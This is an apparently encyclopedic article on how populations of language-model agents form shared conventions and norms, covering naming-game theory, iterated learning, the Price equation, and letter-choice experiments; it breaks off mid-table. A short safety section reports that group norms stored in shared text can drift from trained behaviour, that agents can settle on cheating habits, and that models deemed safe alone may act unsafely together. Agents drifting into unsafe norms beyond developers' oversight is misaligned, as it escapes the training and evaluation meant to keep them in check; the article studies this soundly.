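# Emergent Conventions and the Cultural Evolution of Norms in Populations of Language-Model Agents

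## Conventions, norms and what it means for them to stay anchored to training

An emergent convention is a shared way of acting that develops through a group's interactions, without a plan or instructions. Philosophers and social scientists have long studied such conventions among people, and in the past few years researchers have also looked for them among AI agents that run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Groups of these agents can settle on a common name for a thing, a common opinion, a rule for sharing money or a habit of cheating at work. New agents can then pick up these conventions from text that earlier agents left behind. Developers put much effort into training models to behave in certain ways, so it matters whether a group's conventions stay consistent with that training.

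### How agents learn from each other while their weights stay fixed

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. Developers set the weights in two stages. Pretraining fits them to an enormous body of mostly human writing. Fine-tuning then adjusts them, with examples and feedback, until the model follows instructions, refuses harmful requests and so on. Most experiments on conventions and norms keep the weights fixed. A model's *trained disposition* is how it responds to a given situation with its weights fixed. Dispositions are probabilistic, because models usually choose their words with some randomness and can answer the same prompt differently.

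An *agent* is one running instance of a language model that takes actions or sends messages. Each agent has its own prompt, which is the text the model receives before it answers, and its own memory, which is part of that text. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) gave agents a simple memory in a game where pairs try to pick the same name. Before each move, the prompt lists what the agent and its partner chose in each of the agent's last five meetings, whether the choices matched, and the points that resulted. A new agent starts with an empty list.

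More elaborate systems work on the same principle. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, built teams of agents that write software together. Each agent runs in its own conversation and cannot see the others' reasoning or chat history. The agents share information only by sending messages or putting files in a shared folder. *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (Perez, Léger and colleagues, 2024) studies groups of agents that write stories. Each agent receives an instruction, such as to combine two of the stories that follow into a new one, and then the stories its neighbours have just produced.

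Everything an agent "learns" from others is stored in text. Two agents with identical weights can behave quite differently because they have read different things, and an agent that loses its memory behaves like a newcomer again. A habit can outlast every agent that had it if the text survives and somebody passes it on.

### Conventions and norms

A *convention* is a shared choice among options that would serve equally well, kept because others keep it. Words are the usual example, since any word for a thing will do as long as the listener uses it too. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) explains a Lewisian convention as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. For example, suppose two friends want to have dinner together and like two restaurants equally. Each gets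 a payoff of 1 if they turn up at the same place and 0 if they don't. Once they have a habit of meeting at one restaurant, neither gains by going to the other alone.

Lewis also required common knowledge, meaning that everyone conforms, everyone knows that everyone conforms, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Several philosophers reject this condition as too demanding, and the agents in Ashery and colleagues' game would have trouble meeting it because their prompts don't mention a wider population. The looser definition above suits them better. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor treats arbitrariness as a matter of degree that depends on how likely an outcome was to emerge. If a model strongly favours one word before interacting with other agents, a group's agreement on that word is less arbitrary than it would be if the group could easily have settled on another.

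A *norm* is a shared rule of conduct that can require the individual to give something up and is often backed by reward or punishment. In the donor game, for example, agents must decide whether to give money to a stranger who was stingy to somebody else. A group might have the rule of giving to everybody except the stingy. Giving leaves the giver poorer, so a self-interested agent has a reason to break the rule, but the threat that later partners will refuse to give to it is a reason to comply.

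The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes conventions from social norms by self-interest. I want to use the sign language everybody around me uses, because otherwise I can't communicate. But when everybody around me cooperates, I may be tempted to cheat if nobody is watching. The distinction is not sharp, though. Lewis himself thought that conventions tend to turn into norms, since people come to expect conformity and reproach those who deviate.

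The same encyclopedia entry sets out the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of why people follow costly rules. They do so if they believe that enough others follow the rule (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it too, perhaps on pain of punishment (a normative expectation). If these expectations disappear, the behaviour may disappear too. The entry imagines a large band of thieves moving into an honest community. People stop expecting honesty from one another, and after a while they have no reason to be honest themselves. On this view, a person can be reliably honest in one town and dishonest in the next because they are disposed to be honest only when others are. The idea of a disposition that depends on what others do is also useful for thinking about language models.

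Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, applied Bicchieri's distinction to groups of agents. They note that the same level of cooperation can come from shared expectations, calculation or plain imitation, and that earlier work on language models mostly took converging behaviour as sufficient evidence of a norm. They therefore asked each agent privately, after every round of a game about contributing to a common fund, what contribution was typical and what contribution was socially acceptable. The answers are replies to a prompt and give no direct evidence of what goes on inside the model. The researchers also fed the answers back into later prompts, so asking the question changed how much agents gave. When an experiment records only behaviour, "norm" can mean no more than a stable shared pattern that requires some sacrifice to follow.

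### What makes it cultural evolution

In this field, culture means information that individuals get from one another and that can affect their behaviour. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) argue that populations of language-model agents satisfy the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions under which culture evolves.

- **Variation:** members of the population behave differently. Among agents the differences come from different underlying models and different prompts, and chance in the choice of words adds to them.
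- **Transmission:** behaviour passes from one member to another. An agent reads what another agent wrote, or developers train a new model partly on the output of an old one.
- **Selection:** some behaviours spread more than others. Users and companies keep the agents that do their jobs well and drop the rest.

In their own experiment, the half of the agents with the most resources survives after a series of games, and new agents replace the others. Each new agent reads the survivors' strategies before writing its own. Each round of replacement is a *generation*. Only the text changes between generations, while the weights stay the same. Selection can also act on people's choices about agents. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 users who each choose a model and give it a general attitude. The less successful users copy the choices of the more successful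 ones.

Researchers who study human culture have long disagreed about how much selection explains cultural change. Perez and colleagues describe two schools. The Californian school explains change largely by selection and by biases in whom and what people copy. The Parisian school puts more weight on the non-random changes people make each time they pass something on. Over many repetitions, these changes move stories and customs towards stable forms called attractors. The second explanation is worth taking seriously from the start for language models, because a model that passes on a strategy usually rewrites it. If the rewriting leans in one direction, a population can change a great deal without any selection, and the direction comes from the model's training. Selection by users or by the rules of a game can push the population in a different direction.

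Conventions among agents fit within the wider idea of "machine culture", which Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *Machine culture*, define as culture that machines mediate or generate. They argue that machines now affect variation, transmission and selection at once. Their best-documented example is Go. In 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with a move it estimated a human would play with a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The quality of professional players' decisions had barely improved since 1950 but rose abruptly after the match. Players copied some of the machine's moves and also began to find new ones themselves. Recommender systems influence whom people learn from, and chatbots teach people directly. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) extends the argument, predicting that AI will bring new evolutionary dynamics into culture as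 well as speed up the old ones. Most of these cases involve an exchange between a human and a machine, whereas in a population of agents both parties may be machines.

### Two senses of "anchored"

Whether a group's norms stay anchored to training depends on what we compare them with. The obvious baseline is *individual bias*, the preference an agent shows when asked alone, with no history of interaction. The agent's memory should be empty, because an agent that keeps notes from earlier runs might form conventions by itself. *Convention for One* (2026) argues that a single person can do this to coordinate with her own past and future selves.

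A norm is anchored to training in the narrow sense if the group settles on what an agent already tends to choose alone. The wide sense also includes norms that follow from how the fixed model responds to social situations, even if no agent tends to choose them alone.

An invented example shows how the two can come apart. Agents meet in random pairs, and each decides whether to give its partner a coin. Researchers first test agents one at a time. With an empty memory, an agent gives 20% of the time. The researchers then write a made-up history into the prompt. If the last partner kept its coin, the agent still gives 20% of the time. If the last partner gave, the agent gives 95% of the time. Now put a large number of these agents together. If a fraction *x* of them gives in one round, the fraction that gives in the next is, on average,

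0.95*x* + 0.20(1 − *x*) = 0.20 + 0.75*x*.

The share of givers is 20% in the first round, 35% in the second, 46% in the third and 55% in the fourth. It keeps rising, but more slowly each round, towards 80%, the only share that would stay the same from one round to the next. The group now has a norm of giving, though its members mostly keep their coins when acting alone.

This norm fails the narrow test (80% against 20%) but passes the wide one, because measurements on solitary agents were enough to predict it. The same arithmetic can also produce the opposite result, a stingy population from a model that is generous alone.

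*Drift*, without a qualifier, means a lasting departure of group behaviour from what the same model does alone. The coin-givers have drifted in this sense. Drift in the wide sense would be a lasting departure from the 80% that the measured responses predict. If the group fell to 10% and stayed there, the measurements must have missed something. For example, the agents might have started sending each other arguments for keeping the coin, or users might have kept retiring the generous ones. Biologists also use "drift" for change that happens by chance, which is called *random drift* here.

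Experiments have produced cases of both kinds. When Ashery and colleagues let agents choose any letter of the alphabet, lone agents overwhelmingly picked "A" and so did the groups, so this convention passes the narrow test. With some pairs of letters, lone agents had no detectable preference, yet groups favoured one letter because agents responded unevenly to particular histories of success and failure. Favouritism between groups may be another norm that only the wide sense can account for. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), a bare group label produced only about 2 points of favouritism out of 10 when agents had to give up something of their own to give to others. The paper attributes what looked like group identity mainly to conformity, with agents copying the behaviour they had observed and extending it to strangers with the same label.

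The wide sense is weak because it can be stretched to cover any outcome. With fixed weights, everything an agent does is a response of those weights to some text, so a researcher who is free to measure more responses after the fact can always account for what happened. The test is informative only if the researcher takes the measurements first and bases the prediction on them. Even then, responses to a one-line history may be a poor guide to what a model does after a thousand messages. Sometimes the measurements will predict only part of the result. If agents have no preference between two words and tend to repeat whatever worked last time, a researcher can predict that the group will agree on a word but not which one, because that depends on chance.

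### Why the question matters for AI safety

Training feedback changes weights, and developers mostly give it on the behaviour of single agents. A norm stored in messages or shared files can change from one day to the next without being affected by that feedback. Vallinder and Hughes observed in 2024 that safety evaluations also dealt mainly with single exchanges between one model and one human. In 2026, Srinivasan and colleagues still describe alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended, as something developers instil and check one agent at a time. *Emergence World* (2026) concludes that a model certified as safe in isolation may behave unsafely among models from other companies. Stored text can also cause safety failures. *SEABench* (2026) tests agents that make lasting changes to their own set-up, and found safety failures in 89 of 240 cases where the change was to memory, often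 because an agent's notes had lost the context of when or where a piece of information applied. Those agents were rewriting their own notes, so the result is not direct evidence about groups, but a group that shares its notes is exposed to the same kind of error.

Writers who compare human culture with the development of AI draw different lessons from it. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) disputes the idea that AI capabilities will suddenly leap ahead of the methods that keep AI safe, as human abilities leapt ahead once culture took hold. Pope thinks the human leap had a cause peculiar to evolution. Other animals lose nearly everything they have learned when they die, while culture let humans pass some of it on. Even if only a ten-thousandth of it survived each generation, Pope estimates, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers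 don't discard learning on that scale, so he doesn't expect a similar leap for that reason, though he allows that AI systems doing AI research could cause a fast takeoff. Critics reply that animals already had other ways to pass on what they learned, and that nobody understands the human case well enough to rule out a comparable jump. Vallinder and Hughes note that people developed norms of helping those who help others partly through cultural evolution, and they test whether agents could do the same.

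## What mathematical models predict

In the coin-giving example, a simple rule linked each round to the one before, so the group's eventual behaviour could be calculated from measurements on single agents. Researchers have made similar calculations for populations that need to agree on a name and for chains of learners in which each teaches the next. The Price equation, from biology, divides any change between generations into the effects of selection and imperfect copying. Most of this theory is older than language-model agents, so nobody designed it to fit their behaviour.

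### The naming game

The computer scientist Luc Steels introduced the naming game in 1995, and *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues, 2006) reduced it to a minimal version. In this version, a population of *N* agents needs a name for one object, and at first no agent has one. In each round, two agents meet at random, one as speaker and one as hearer.

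1. The speaker picks at random one of the words it knows and says it. If it knows none, it invents one.
2. If the hearer doesn't know the word, the round is a failure and the hearer adds the word to its list.
3. If the hearer does know the word, the round is a success and both agents forget every other word.

The game assumes that any agent can meet any other, that two agents never invent the same word, and that no word is more attractive than another. Agents don't keep track of which words have worked before.

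Early on, nearly every round fails. The agents invent about *N*/2 words between them, and each failure adds a word to somebody's list. Once the lists overlap, successes become more common, and each success removes many words at once. Agreement then comes quite suddenly, and more suddenly in larger populations.

The population is also certain to reach consensus eventually. From any state, one agent could speak twice to each of the others, always using the same word. The first time, the hearer learns the word if it doesn't already know it. The second time, both agents drop all their other words. This sequence takes 2(*N* − 1) rounds and is extremely unlikely, but there are endless chances for it to occur. Once every agent knows only that word, no other can appear.

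The number of rounds needed grows roughly as *N*^1.5. To see where this comes from, suppose that each agent knows about *k* words when the total number of words is at its peak. With *N*/2 words in circulation, the hearer knows the speaker's word with a probability of about 2*k*/*N*. A success removes about 2*k* words, while a failure adds one. At the peak the gains and losses cancel, and most rounds are still failures, so

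2*k* × 2*k*/*N* ≈ 1, which gives *k* ≈ √*N*/2.

The whole population therefore holds a number of words proportional to *N*^1.5. Each failure adds only one word, so reaching that total takes on the order of *N*^1.5 rounds. In simulations, eliminating the losing words takes about as many rounds again. A population 100 times larger needs about 1,000 times as many rounds, or ten times as many per agent.

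The time to reach consensus also depends on which agents can interact. Baronchelli (2017), in *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game*, reports that *N* agents in a line who talk only to their neighbours need about *N*³ rounds to agree on a word. Each neighbourhood quickly settles on its own word, and then the borders between neighbourhoods move randomly. In networks where a short chain of links connects almost any two agents, the time grows as about *N*^1.4.

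### Why one of two equal words wins

Baronchelli, Loreto and Steels (2008), in *In-depth analysis of the Naming Game dynamics*, give equations for a large population with only two words, A and B. Let *a* be the share of agents who know only A, *b* the share who know only B, and *c* the share who know both. If one unit of time is *N* rounds, then

d*a*/d*t* = −*ab* + *c*² + *ac*
d*b*/d*t* = −*ab* + *c*² + *bc*.

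Subtracting the second line from the first gives d(*a* − *b*)/d*t* = *c*(*a* − *b*). As long as some agents know both words, whichever word is ahead increases its lead, and the lead grows faster as it gets bigger. This happens because each agent who knows both words will drop one after its next success, and it is more likely to succeed with the word that more partners know.

An exact tie can persist in the equations, with 38.2% of agents knowing only A, 38.2% only B and 23.6% both. *General three-state model with biased population replacement* (2014) identifies this balance as a saddle point: the population returns to it after some disturbances but moves away after any that gives one word a lead. In a population of 1,000 agents where 392 know only A, 372 only B and 236 both, A's lead of 20 agents will double after about 3,000 rounds, or six per agent. Real populations never stay at the balance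 point because chance soon gives one word a lead.

Words that appear earlier are more likely to win, though. In the 2008 simulations with 1,000 agents and free invention, a word that appeared 150 rounds after another had only about 37% of the earlier word's chance of winning. When two groups with different words merge, the equations predict that the larger group's word always wins, even if the split is 51 to 49. In simulations, the smaller group's word sometimes wins by chance, but less often as the total population grows.

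Agents that run on a language model may well prefer one of the words. Lanchier (2013), in *The naming game in language dynamics revisited*, gives each word a "fitness", which affects how often its users get to speak and how often an agent who knows both words says it. If A's fitness is 1.1 times B's, agents who know both say A about 52% of the time. Lanchier's equations imply that in a large, well-mixed population that starts evenly split, any fitness advantage, however small, leads everyone to adopt A. Unanimity that grows from a slight individual preference is one form of *collective bias*, a tendency of the group to settle on one option more often than individual bias predicts. In a small group, the less preferred word can still win by chance.

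Replacing a settled word is much harder. If everybody uses B and one agent learns A, A can take over a large, well-mixed population only if its fitness is more than three times B's, which means that agents who know both words say A over 75% of the time. This threshold understates the difficulty for language-model agents, because in Lanchier's game A's users also speak more often, and a mere preference for a word wouldn't have that effect. If the preference affects only what an agent says when it knows both words, then in half of the meetings between such an agent and a B-user, the B-user speaks and the agent who knows both words forgets A. A would have to be said in more than half of these meetings to spread, which is impossible. So a preference too weak to replace an existing convention can still determine which convention forms in the first place.

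Some versions of the game do not end in agreement. Baronchelli also describes agents who drop their other words after only some of their successes. If they do so too rarely, two words survive indefinitely, and if they do so even more rarely, three or more survive. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) let a language model decide whether the hearer accepts a word, and work out when a population using two words should settle on one. This should happen when 3*p* − 2*q* > 1, where *p* is the probability that the hearer accepts a word it knows and *q* is the probability that it wrongly accepts one it doesn't know. Agents that never accept unknown words must therefore accept known ones more than a third of the time to reach agreement. In all these games an agent responds to one partner at a time, whereas the Curie-Weiss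 model, borrowed from the physics of magnets, suits agents who can see what the whole group is doing.

### Iterated learning

Unlike the naming game, iterated learning has generations. Each learner infers a rule from the previous learner's behaviour, then produces behaviour for the next one to learn from. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses what happens when the learners follow Bayes' rule. Such a learner starts with a *prior*, a probability for each possible rule before it has seen any evidence. It multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the evidence under that rule, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the *posterior*. Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of the prior as a measure of how much evidence a learner would need before adopting a rule. The prior covers everything that makes a rule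 easy or hard to learn.

The learner still has to choose a rule. A *sampler* picks one at random, weighted by posterior probability, so a rule with a probability of 78% is picked 78% of the time. A *maximiser* always picks the most probable rule.

Suppose there are two rules, "share" and "keep", with prior probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Each learner sees one signal from its teacher, which matches the teacher's rule 60% of the time. Imagine 100 chains in which 70 of the current teachers follow "share" and 30 follow "keep".

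- The sharers send 42 "share" signals and 28 "keep" signals. The keepers send 12 "share" signals and 18 "keep" signals.
- Of the 54 learners who see "share", a fraction 42/54 adopt sharing, which makes 42 sharers.
- Of the 46 who see "keep", a fraction 28/46 adopt sharing, which makes another 28.

The new generation has 70 sharers, as before. Griffiths and Kalish prove that whenever the teachers' rules are distributed according to the prior, the learners' rules are too, for any number of rules and any kind of signal.

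The probability of sharing also converges to 70% from other starting points. If the first teacher keeps, the first learner shares with a probability of 67.6%, the second with 69.9% and the third with almost exactly 70%. This happens because the first teacher supplies evidence only once, while the prior affects every learner. More accurate signals slow the convergence but don't change the final probability. With signals that are right 95% of the time, the probability of sharing is 15% after one generation, 50% after five and 64% after ten.

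With a 60% signal, by contrast, all maximisers share from the first generation on. Even a learner who sees "keep" compares 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 for sharing with 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for keeping, and shares. This happens whenever the signal's error rate (here 0.4) is higher than the prior probability of the less favoured rule (here 0.3). With an 80% signal, a learner who sees "keep" compares 0.14 for sharing with 0.24 for keeping, and keeps. Maximisers now follow every signal they see. Errors are equally common in both directions, so in the long run half of the maximisers share and the prior has no influence on the result.

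| Share of learners who adopt "share" | Signal right 60% of the time | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samplers, one generation after a teacher who keeps | 68% | 48% | 15% |
| Samplers, in the long run | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Maximisers, in the long run | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The result for samplers requires all learners to have the same prior and to know how reliable the signals are. It also requires that any rule can eventually be replaced by any other. Perfect signals would prevent this, because the first teacher's rule would last forever. Finally, each learner must have only one teacher. If learners see the behaviour of several teachers but choose one rule to explain it all, the outcome no longer depends on the prior alone.

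### Do language models learn like this?

*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies iterated learning to language models. Each generation reads examples from the one before, may refine its ideas by testing them on a task, and writes examples for the next. The task filters out unsuitable rules. Ren and colleagues treat the models as maximisers and argue that they end up confident in a single rule, one that the prior favours among those that pass the filter. A small initial bias would then become a large one. The 50% figures in the table show that this isn't true of all maximisers. It happens only if the evidence passed on is weak enough for the prior to outweigh it.

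Their experiments fit the weaker claim. Models including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku had to work out which of five objects switched on a light, then write examples for the next generation. Without a filter, the models' uncertainty about the rule fell almost to zero over the generations. The researchers then planted a bias by renaming one object "screen" and adding a sentence to the prompt about turning the screen off after the experiment. The models increasingly settled on rules that listed the screen as "off", especially when the examples gave little evidence against it.

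Filters helped to control the result. In one test, the correct rule fitted the eight starting examples and listed the screen as "off". An older version of GPT-3.5 ended on this rule in 15% of runs without a filter and in 45% when an outside program checked its proposed rules against the examples. In another task, a model extended a list of acronyms by imitating its own earlier ones. The share of acronyms that were common words rose from 4 in 20 to about 94%. When the researchers passed on only the uncommon ones, the share was 25%, though it varied widely between runs.

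To connect this to the theory, Ren and colleagues assume that *in-context learning*, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt, approximates Bayesian inference. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) make the same assumption in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, but they treat GPT-4 as a sampler and estimate its prior from the end of a chain of prompts. If they are right, the chain preserves the proportions of the prior, whereas if Ren and colleagues are right, it exaggerates them. Changing how randomly a model chooses its words doesn't show which view is correct, because choosing the most likely next word isn't the same as choosing the most likely rule.

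There are further reasons for doubt. Ren and colleagues couldn't measure the prior directly in the light experiment because the models needed at least one example to do the task. The planted bias also shows that one sentence in the prompt can shift the prior, so training doesn't fix it permanently. A chain can also change direction. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained models on text from earlier generations, and the systematic link between form and meaning first strengthened and then weakened, a pattern that a bias that simply grew would not produce. Guo and colleagues call the connection with iterated learning a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence.

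The theory may still be useful if language models are only roughly Bayesian. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners that didn't follow Bayes' rule showed the same general tendencies, because they too were imperfect at learning and at reproducing what they had learned. For language models, it therefore seems safer to predict the direction of change than to predict that a population will stop at exactly 70%.

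### The Price equation

Iterated learning leaves out selection, since every learner gets to teach the next one. The population geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that covers both selection and changes in copying. Let *z* be a member's trait, such as the percentage of its money that it donates. Let *w* be the number of its descendants in the next generation, counting the member itself if it survives, and let Δ*z* be the average difference between its descendants and itself. The change in the population's average trait is then

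change in mean *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w* Δ*z*)/*w̄*,

where *w̄* is the average number of descendants, Cov is the covariance and E is the average over the current members. The covariance is positive if members with a high *z* tend to leave more descendants, so the first term is the effect of selection. The second term is the effect of biased transmission. For agents that pass on written strategies, it reflects the *rewriting bias*, the direction in which a model changes a text when passing it on, apart from any selection.

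In a hypothetical population, four agents donate 30%, 40%, 42% and 48%, an average of 40%. The agents that donate 42% and 48% survive, and their average is 45%. Two newcomers each read a different survivor's strategy and write their own. The newcomers donate 47% and 53%, an average of 50%. The next generation combines the survivors and newcomers, so its average is 47.5%.

Each survivor has two descendants, itself and its newcomer, and the other agents have none. Selection raised the average by 5 points, from 40% to 45%. The survivors then stayed the same, while the newcomers added 5 points to what they had read. Newcomers make up half of the generation, so rewriting raised the average by another 2.5 points, for a total rise of 7.5 points.

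The Price equation is true by definition, so no experiment can refute it, and it doesn't explain why the generous agents survived. Generosity may have helped them survive, or with only four agents it may have been luck. The split also depends on who counts as whose parent. In Vallinder and Hughes' experiment, newcomers read the strategies of the survivors as a group, so applying the calculation above would mean assuming that every survivor had the same influence. If the newcomers mostly imitated the most generous survivor, some of the 2.5 points would be due to selection.

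Predicting several generations ahead also requires knowing how the two effects change as the population changes. Suppose that newcomers always move a quarter of the way from what they read towards 65%, which fits the example, where they moved from 45% to 50%. Without selection, the population would approach 65% from any starting point, so 65% is an attractor. If selection also adds 1 point in every generation, the population settles at 72%. At that level, selection raises the survivors' average to 73%, the newcomers rewrite this as 71%, and the two halves together average 72% again. A weak but steady selection pressure can therefore hold a population well away from the level that rewriting alone would produce.

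### Telling anchoring from drift

A single run of a naming game is weak evidence about anchoring. If agents have no preference between two words, about half of all fresh runs should end on each. If they slightly prefer A, nearly all large groups that start evenly split should choose A. Both patterns are anchored in the wide sense because they follow from how single agents respond. Fresh groups would provide evidence of drift in the wide sense if they kept choosing the word their members liked less, or if they leaned heavily towards one word when earlier tests of single agents, including tests with made-up histories, gave no reason to expect it. A group that inherits the word its members like less and keeps it has drifted from what they would do alone, but it is still anchored in the wide sense because the theory predicts that it will keep the word.

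Chains of samplers that begin with "share" and chains that begin with "keep" should end up with the same mixture. That mixture should match the prior, which researchers need to measure separately because inferring it from the end of the chain would make the test circular. A chain that settled at 20% sharing despite a prior of 70% would have drifted. Chains that remain apart are harder to interpret because they may still be converging. With a 95% signal, two chains with opposite starting points would still differ by 29 percentage points after five generations and by 9 after ten, although both were heading for 70%. Maximisers can drift in the narrow sense while behaving as the theory predicts. With an 80% signal, each would share if asked alone, but only half of them would share in a long chain.

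The rewriting term in the Price equation can be compared with how the same model changes a strategy outside any population. If the two match and rewriting accounts for most of the change, the norm is anchored to the model's dispositions. If selection accounts for most of the change, the norm also depends on the rules of the game or the choices of users, and may change when they do. The population at 72% would fall back towards 65% if selection stopped. But a large selection term doesn't prove drift, because selection may favour what the model already tends to do.

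## Experiments in which agents settle on a shared name

In the classical naming game, the rules determine how an agent responds to success and failure. A language-model agent's responses depend on its training, so researchers have to measure them. In the best-known experiment of this kind, published by Ashery and colleagues in *Science Advances* in 2025, groups agreed on names, and often on names that lone agents did not prefer. Critics replied that the models had already learned how to play such games from descriptions in their training data.

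### Twenty-four agents and ten letters

In the main experiment, a program repeatedly picks two of 24 agents at random, and each chooses one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt lists its last five meetings.

The prompt describes a partnership game that Player 1 plays with Player 2 for 100 rounds, and the agent has to name the letter that Player 1 should pick. The prompt doesn't mention that the agent belongs to a larger group or that its partner changes. The agent therefore has a reason to match its current partner, but no reason to seek agreement across the whole group. The program also shuffles the list of letters before every choice, so agents can't agree simply by picking the first one.

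The prompt includes an instruction to think step by step, but the agent has to give its letter before its reasons, and replies can't exceed six tokens (words or parts of words). Ashery and colleagues wanted the letter first because they feared that written reasoning would amplify the model's biases. The agents therefore react to the history without first reasoning in writing. The researchers also quizzed the agents on the rules, the history and the scores. Accuracy was nearly always above 80%, although Llama 2 was poor at counting its own past choices.

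Groups of all four models agreed on a letter. The models were Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, each in the version with 70 billion weights, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most early meetings failed because several letters were about equally popular, and then one letter rapidly took over. Three of the models reached consensus by about round 15, while Llama 2 took longer. (The number of meetings in a round grows with the size of the group.)

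In further tests with Llama 3, groups of 200 agents agreed in about as many rounds as smaller groups, and groups that could use all 26 letters also agreed. In the classical game, larger groups need more meetings per agent. These agents chose from a fixed list of letters, so larger groups did not have more letters to eliminate than smaller ones.

### Why one letter wins

Some letters won far more often than others, which suggests that the letters were not equally attractive. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M, and compared lone agents that had no history with groups of 24.

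| Model | Lone agents that chose M | Groups that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |

None of the percentages for lone agents differs detectably from 50%, in samples of 5,000 choices for Llama 3 and 10,000 for the others. Lone Llama 3 agents chose M slightly less often than Q, yet every Llama 3 group settled on M, so a small undetected preference for M can't explain that result.

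The evidence for Claude is weaker, because a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as its 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. The strength of the effect also depends on the names. Llama 3 groups chose X over Y and "Alice" over "Bob" in all 40 runs, but F over J in only 24 of 40, which could easily be chance.

To trace the bias to its source, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 the possible histories of an agent's first meetings and recorded its next choice. With no history, it chose M 50.8% of the time. After one meeting, it repeated its letter 99.4% of the time if the letters had matched, and switched to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time if they hadn't. Averaged over the four possible histories, it chose M 48.7% of the time, so there was still no detectable bias.

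The bias appeared at the third meeting. The table gives the probability that the agent picks the letter its latest partner used.

| First two meetings | Latest partner said M | Latest partner said Q |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, failure | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| Success, failure | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Failure, success | 100% | 99.6% |
| Success, success | 99.9% | 98.9% |

Each row compares two histories that are identical except that M and Q are swapped. An agent that treated the letters alike would have the same percentage in both columns. An agent that said M to a partner who said Q, then said Q to a partner who said M, follows its latest partner back to M 84.8% of the time. When the letters are swapped, the agent goes back to Q only 45.1% of the time.

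Averaged over all eight histories, the agent now chooses M 56.3% of the time. Agents that have failed twice account for nearly four-fifths of the excess over 50%, and they are common early on, when about half of all meetings fail. Once M is slightly ahead, its lead reinforces itself, as in the classical game.

The agreement on M therefore fails the narrow test of anchoring, because lone agents don't prefer M, but it should pass the wide test. An agent in this game has little to respond to except its memory. With two letters and five remembered meetings, there are only 4⁵ = 1,024 possible full memories, so researchers can measure a model's response to each. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) uses this to simulate large populations. It looks up each agent's choice in a table of probabilities extracted from the model in advance, instead of running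 the model at every meeting.

Ariel Flint Ashery, lead author of the 2025 study, said in *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help* (City St George's) that what agents do together "can't be reduced to what they do alone". This is true of agents with an empty memory, but misleading if "alone" includes a single agent's responses to made-up histories, which Ashery and colleagues used to explain the bias. The prediction does require the whole table of those responses, along with how often each memory occurs. After one meeting the agent leaned slightly towards Q, so a forecast from that stage would have picked the wrong letter.

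### The same model before fine-tuning

Ashery and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3.1 that had only been pretrained, to see whether fine-tuning had caused the bias. On its own, this version preferred Q to M, so they tried pairs of random six-character strings until they found two that it chose almost equally often, "XtmT2C" and "hsa1P6". With no history, it chose hsa1P6 50.6% of the time. After one meeting the figure rose to 63.0%, averaged over the possible histories, and after two it was 59.2%.

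Uneven responses to history can therefore arise without fine-tuning, and in this model they presumably come from pretraining. Fine-tuning may still add biases or change which name a group favours, but the test can't show whether it does, because the two versions of the model were given different names.

The pretrained model was also less likely to repeat a successful choice. After a match, it repeated hsa1P6 68.9% of the time and XtmT2C only 46.6% of the time, whereas the fine-tuned model repeated a successful letter about 99% of the time. Fine-tuning thus seems to have strengthened this tendency, which lets a group keep a name. If two agents each independently choose hsa1P6 63% of the time, they match in only 53% of their meetings. The researchers measured only the first three choices of single agents, so it is unknown whether a group running on the pretrained model would ever agree on a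 name.

### Memory, networks and the listener's decision

In the 2025 experiment, any agent could meet any other. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (*Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, 2026) placed 16 agents in fixed networks where each could meet only three neighbours. The agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and chose among ten letters, with the same rewards as in the 2025 experiment. In 2,000 tests without a history, the model had no detectable preference for any letter.

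The study compares eight networks and three memory lengths (two, five and ten meetings) over 432 runs. In the four "decentralised" networks, short chains of links connect all the agents. The four "centralised" networks have tighter clusters or longer chains. A run counts as settled once the number of letters in use stops rising above its final level, even if agents still use several letters.

| | Memory of 2 | Memory of 10 |
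|---|---|---|
| Decentralised: successful meetings at the end | 99.6% | 85.2% |
| Decentralised: meetings needed to settle | 419 | 615 |
| Centralised: successful meetings at the end | 94.2% | 89.1% |
| Centralised: meetings needed to settle | 926 | 190 |

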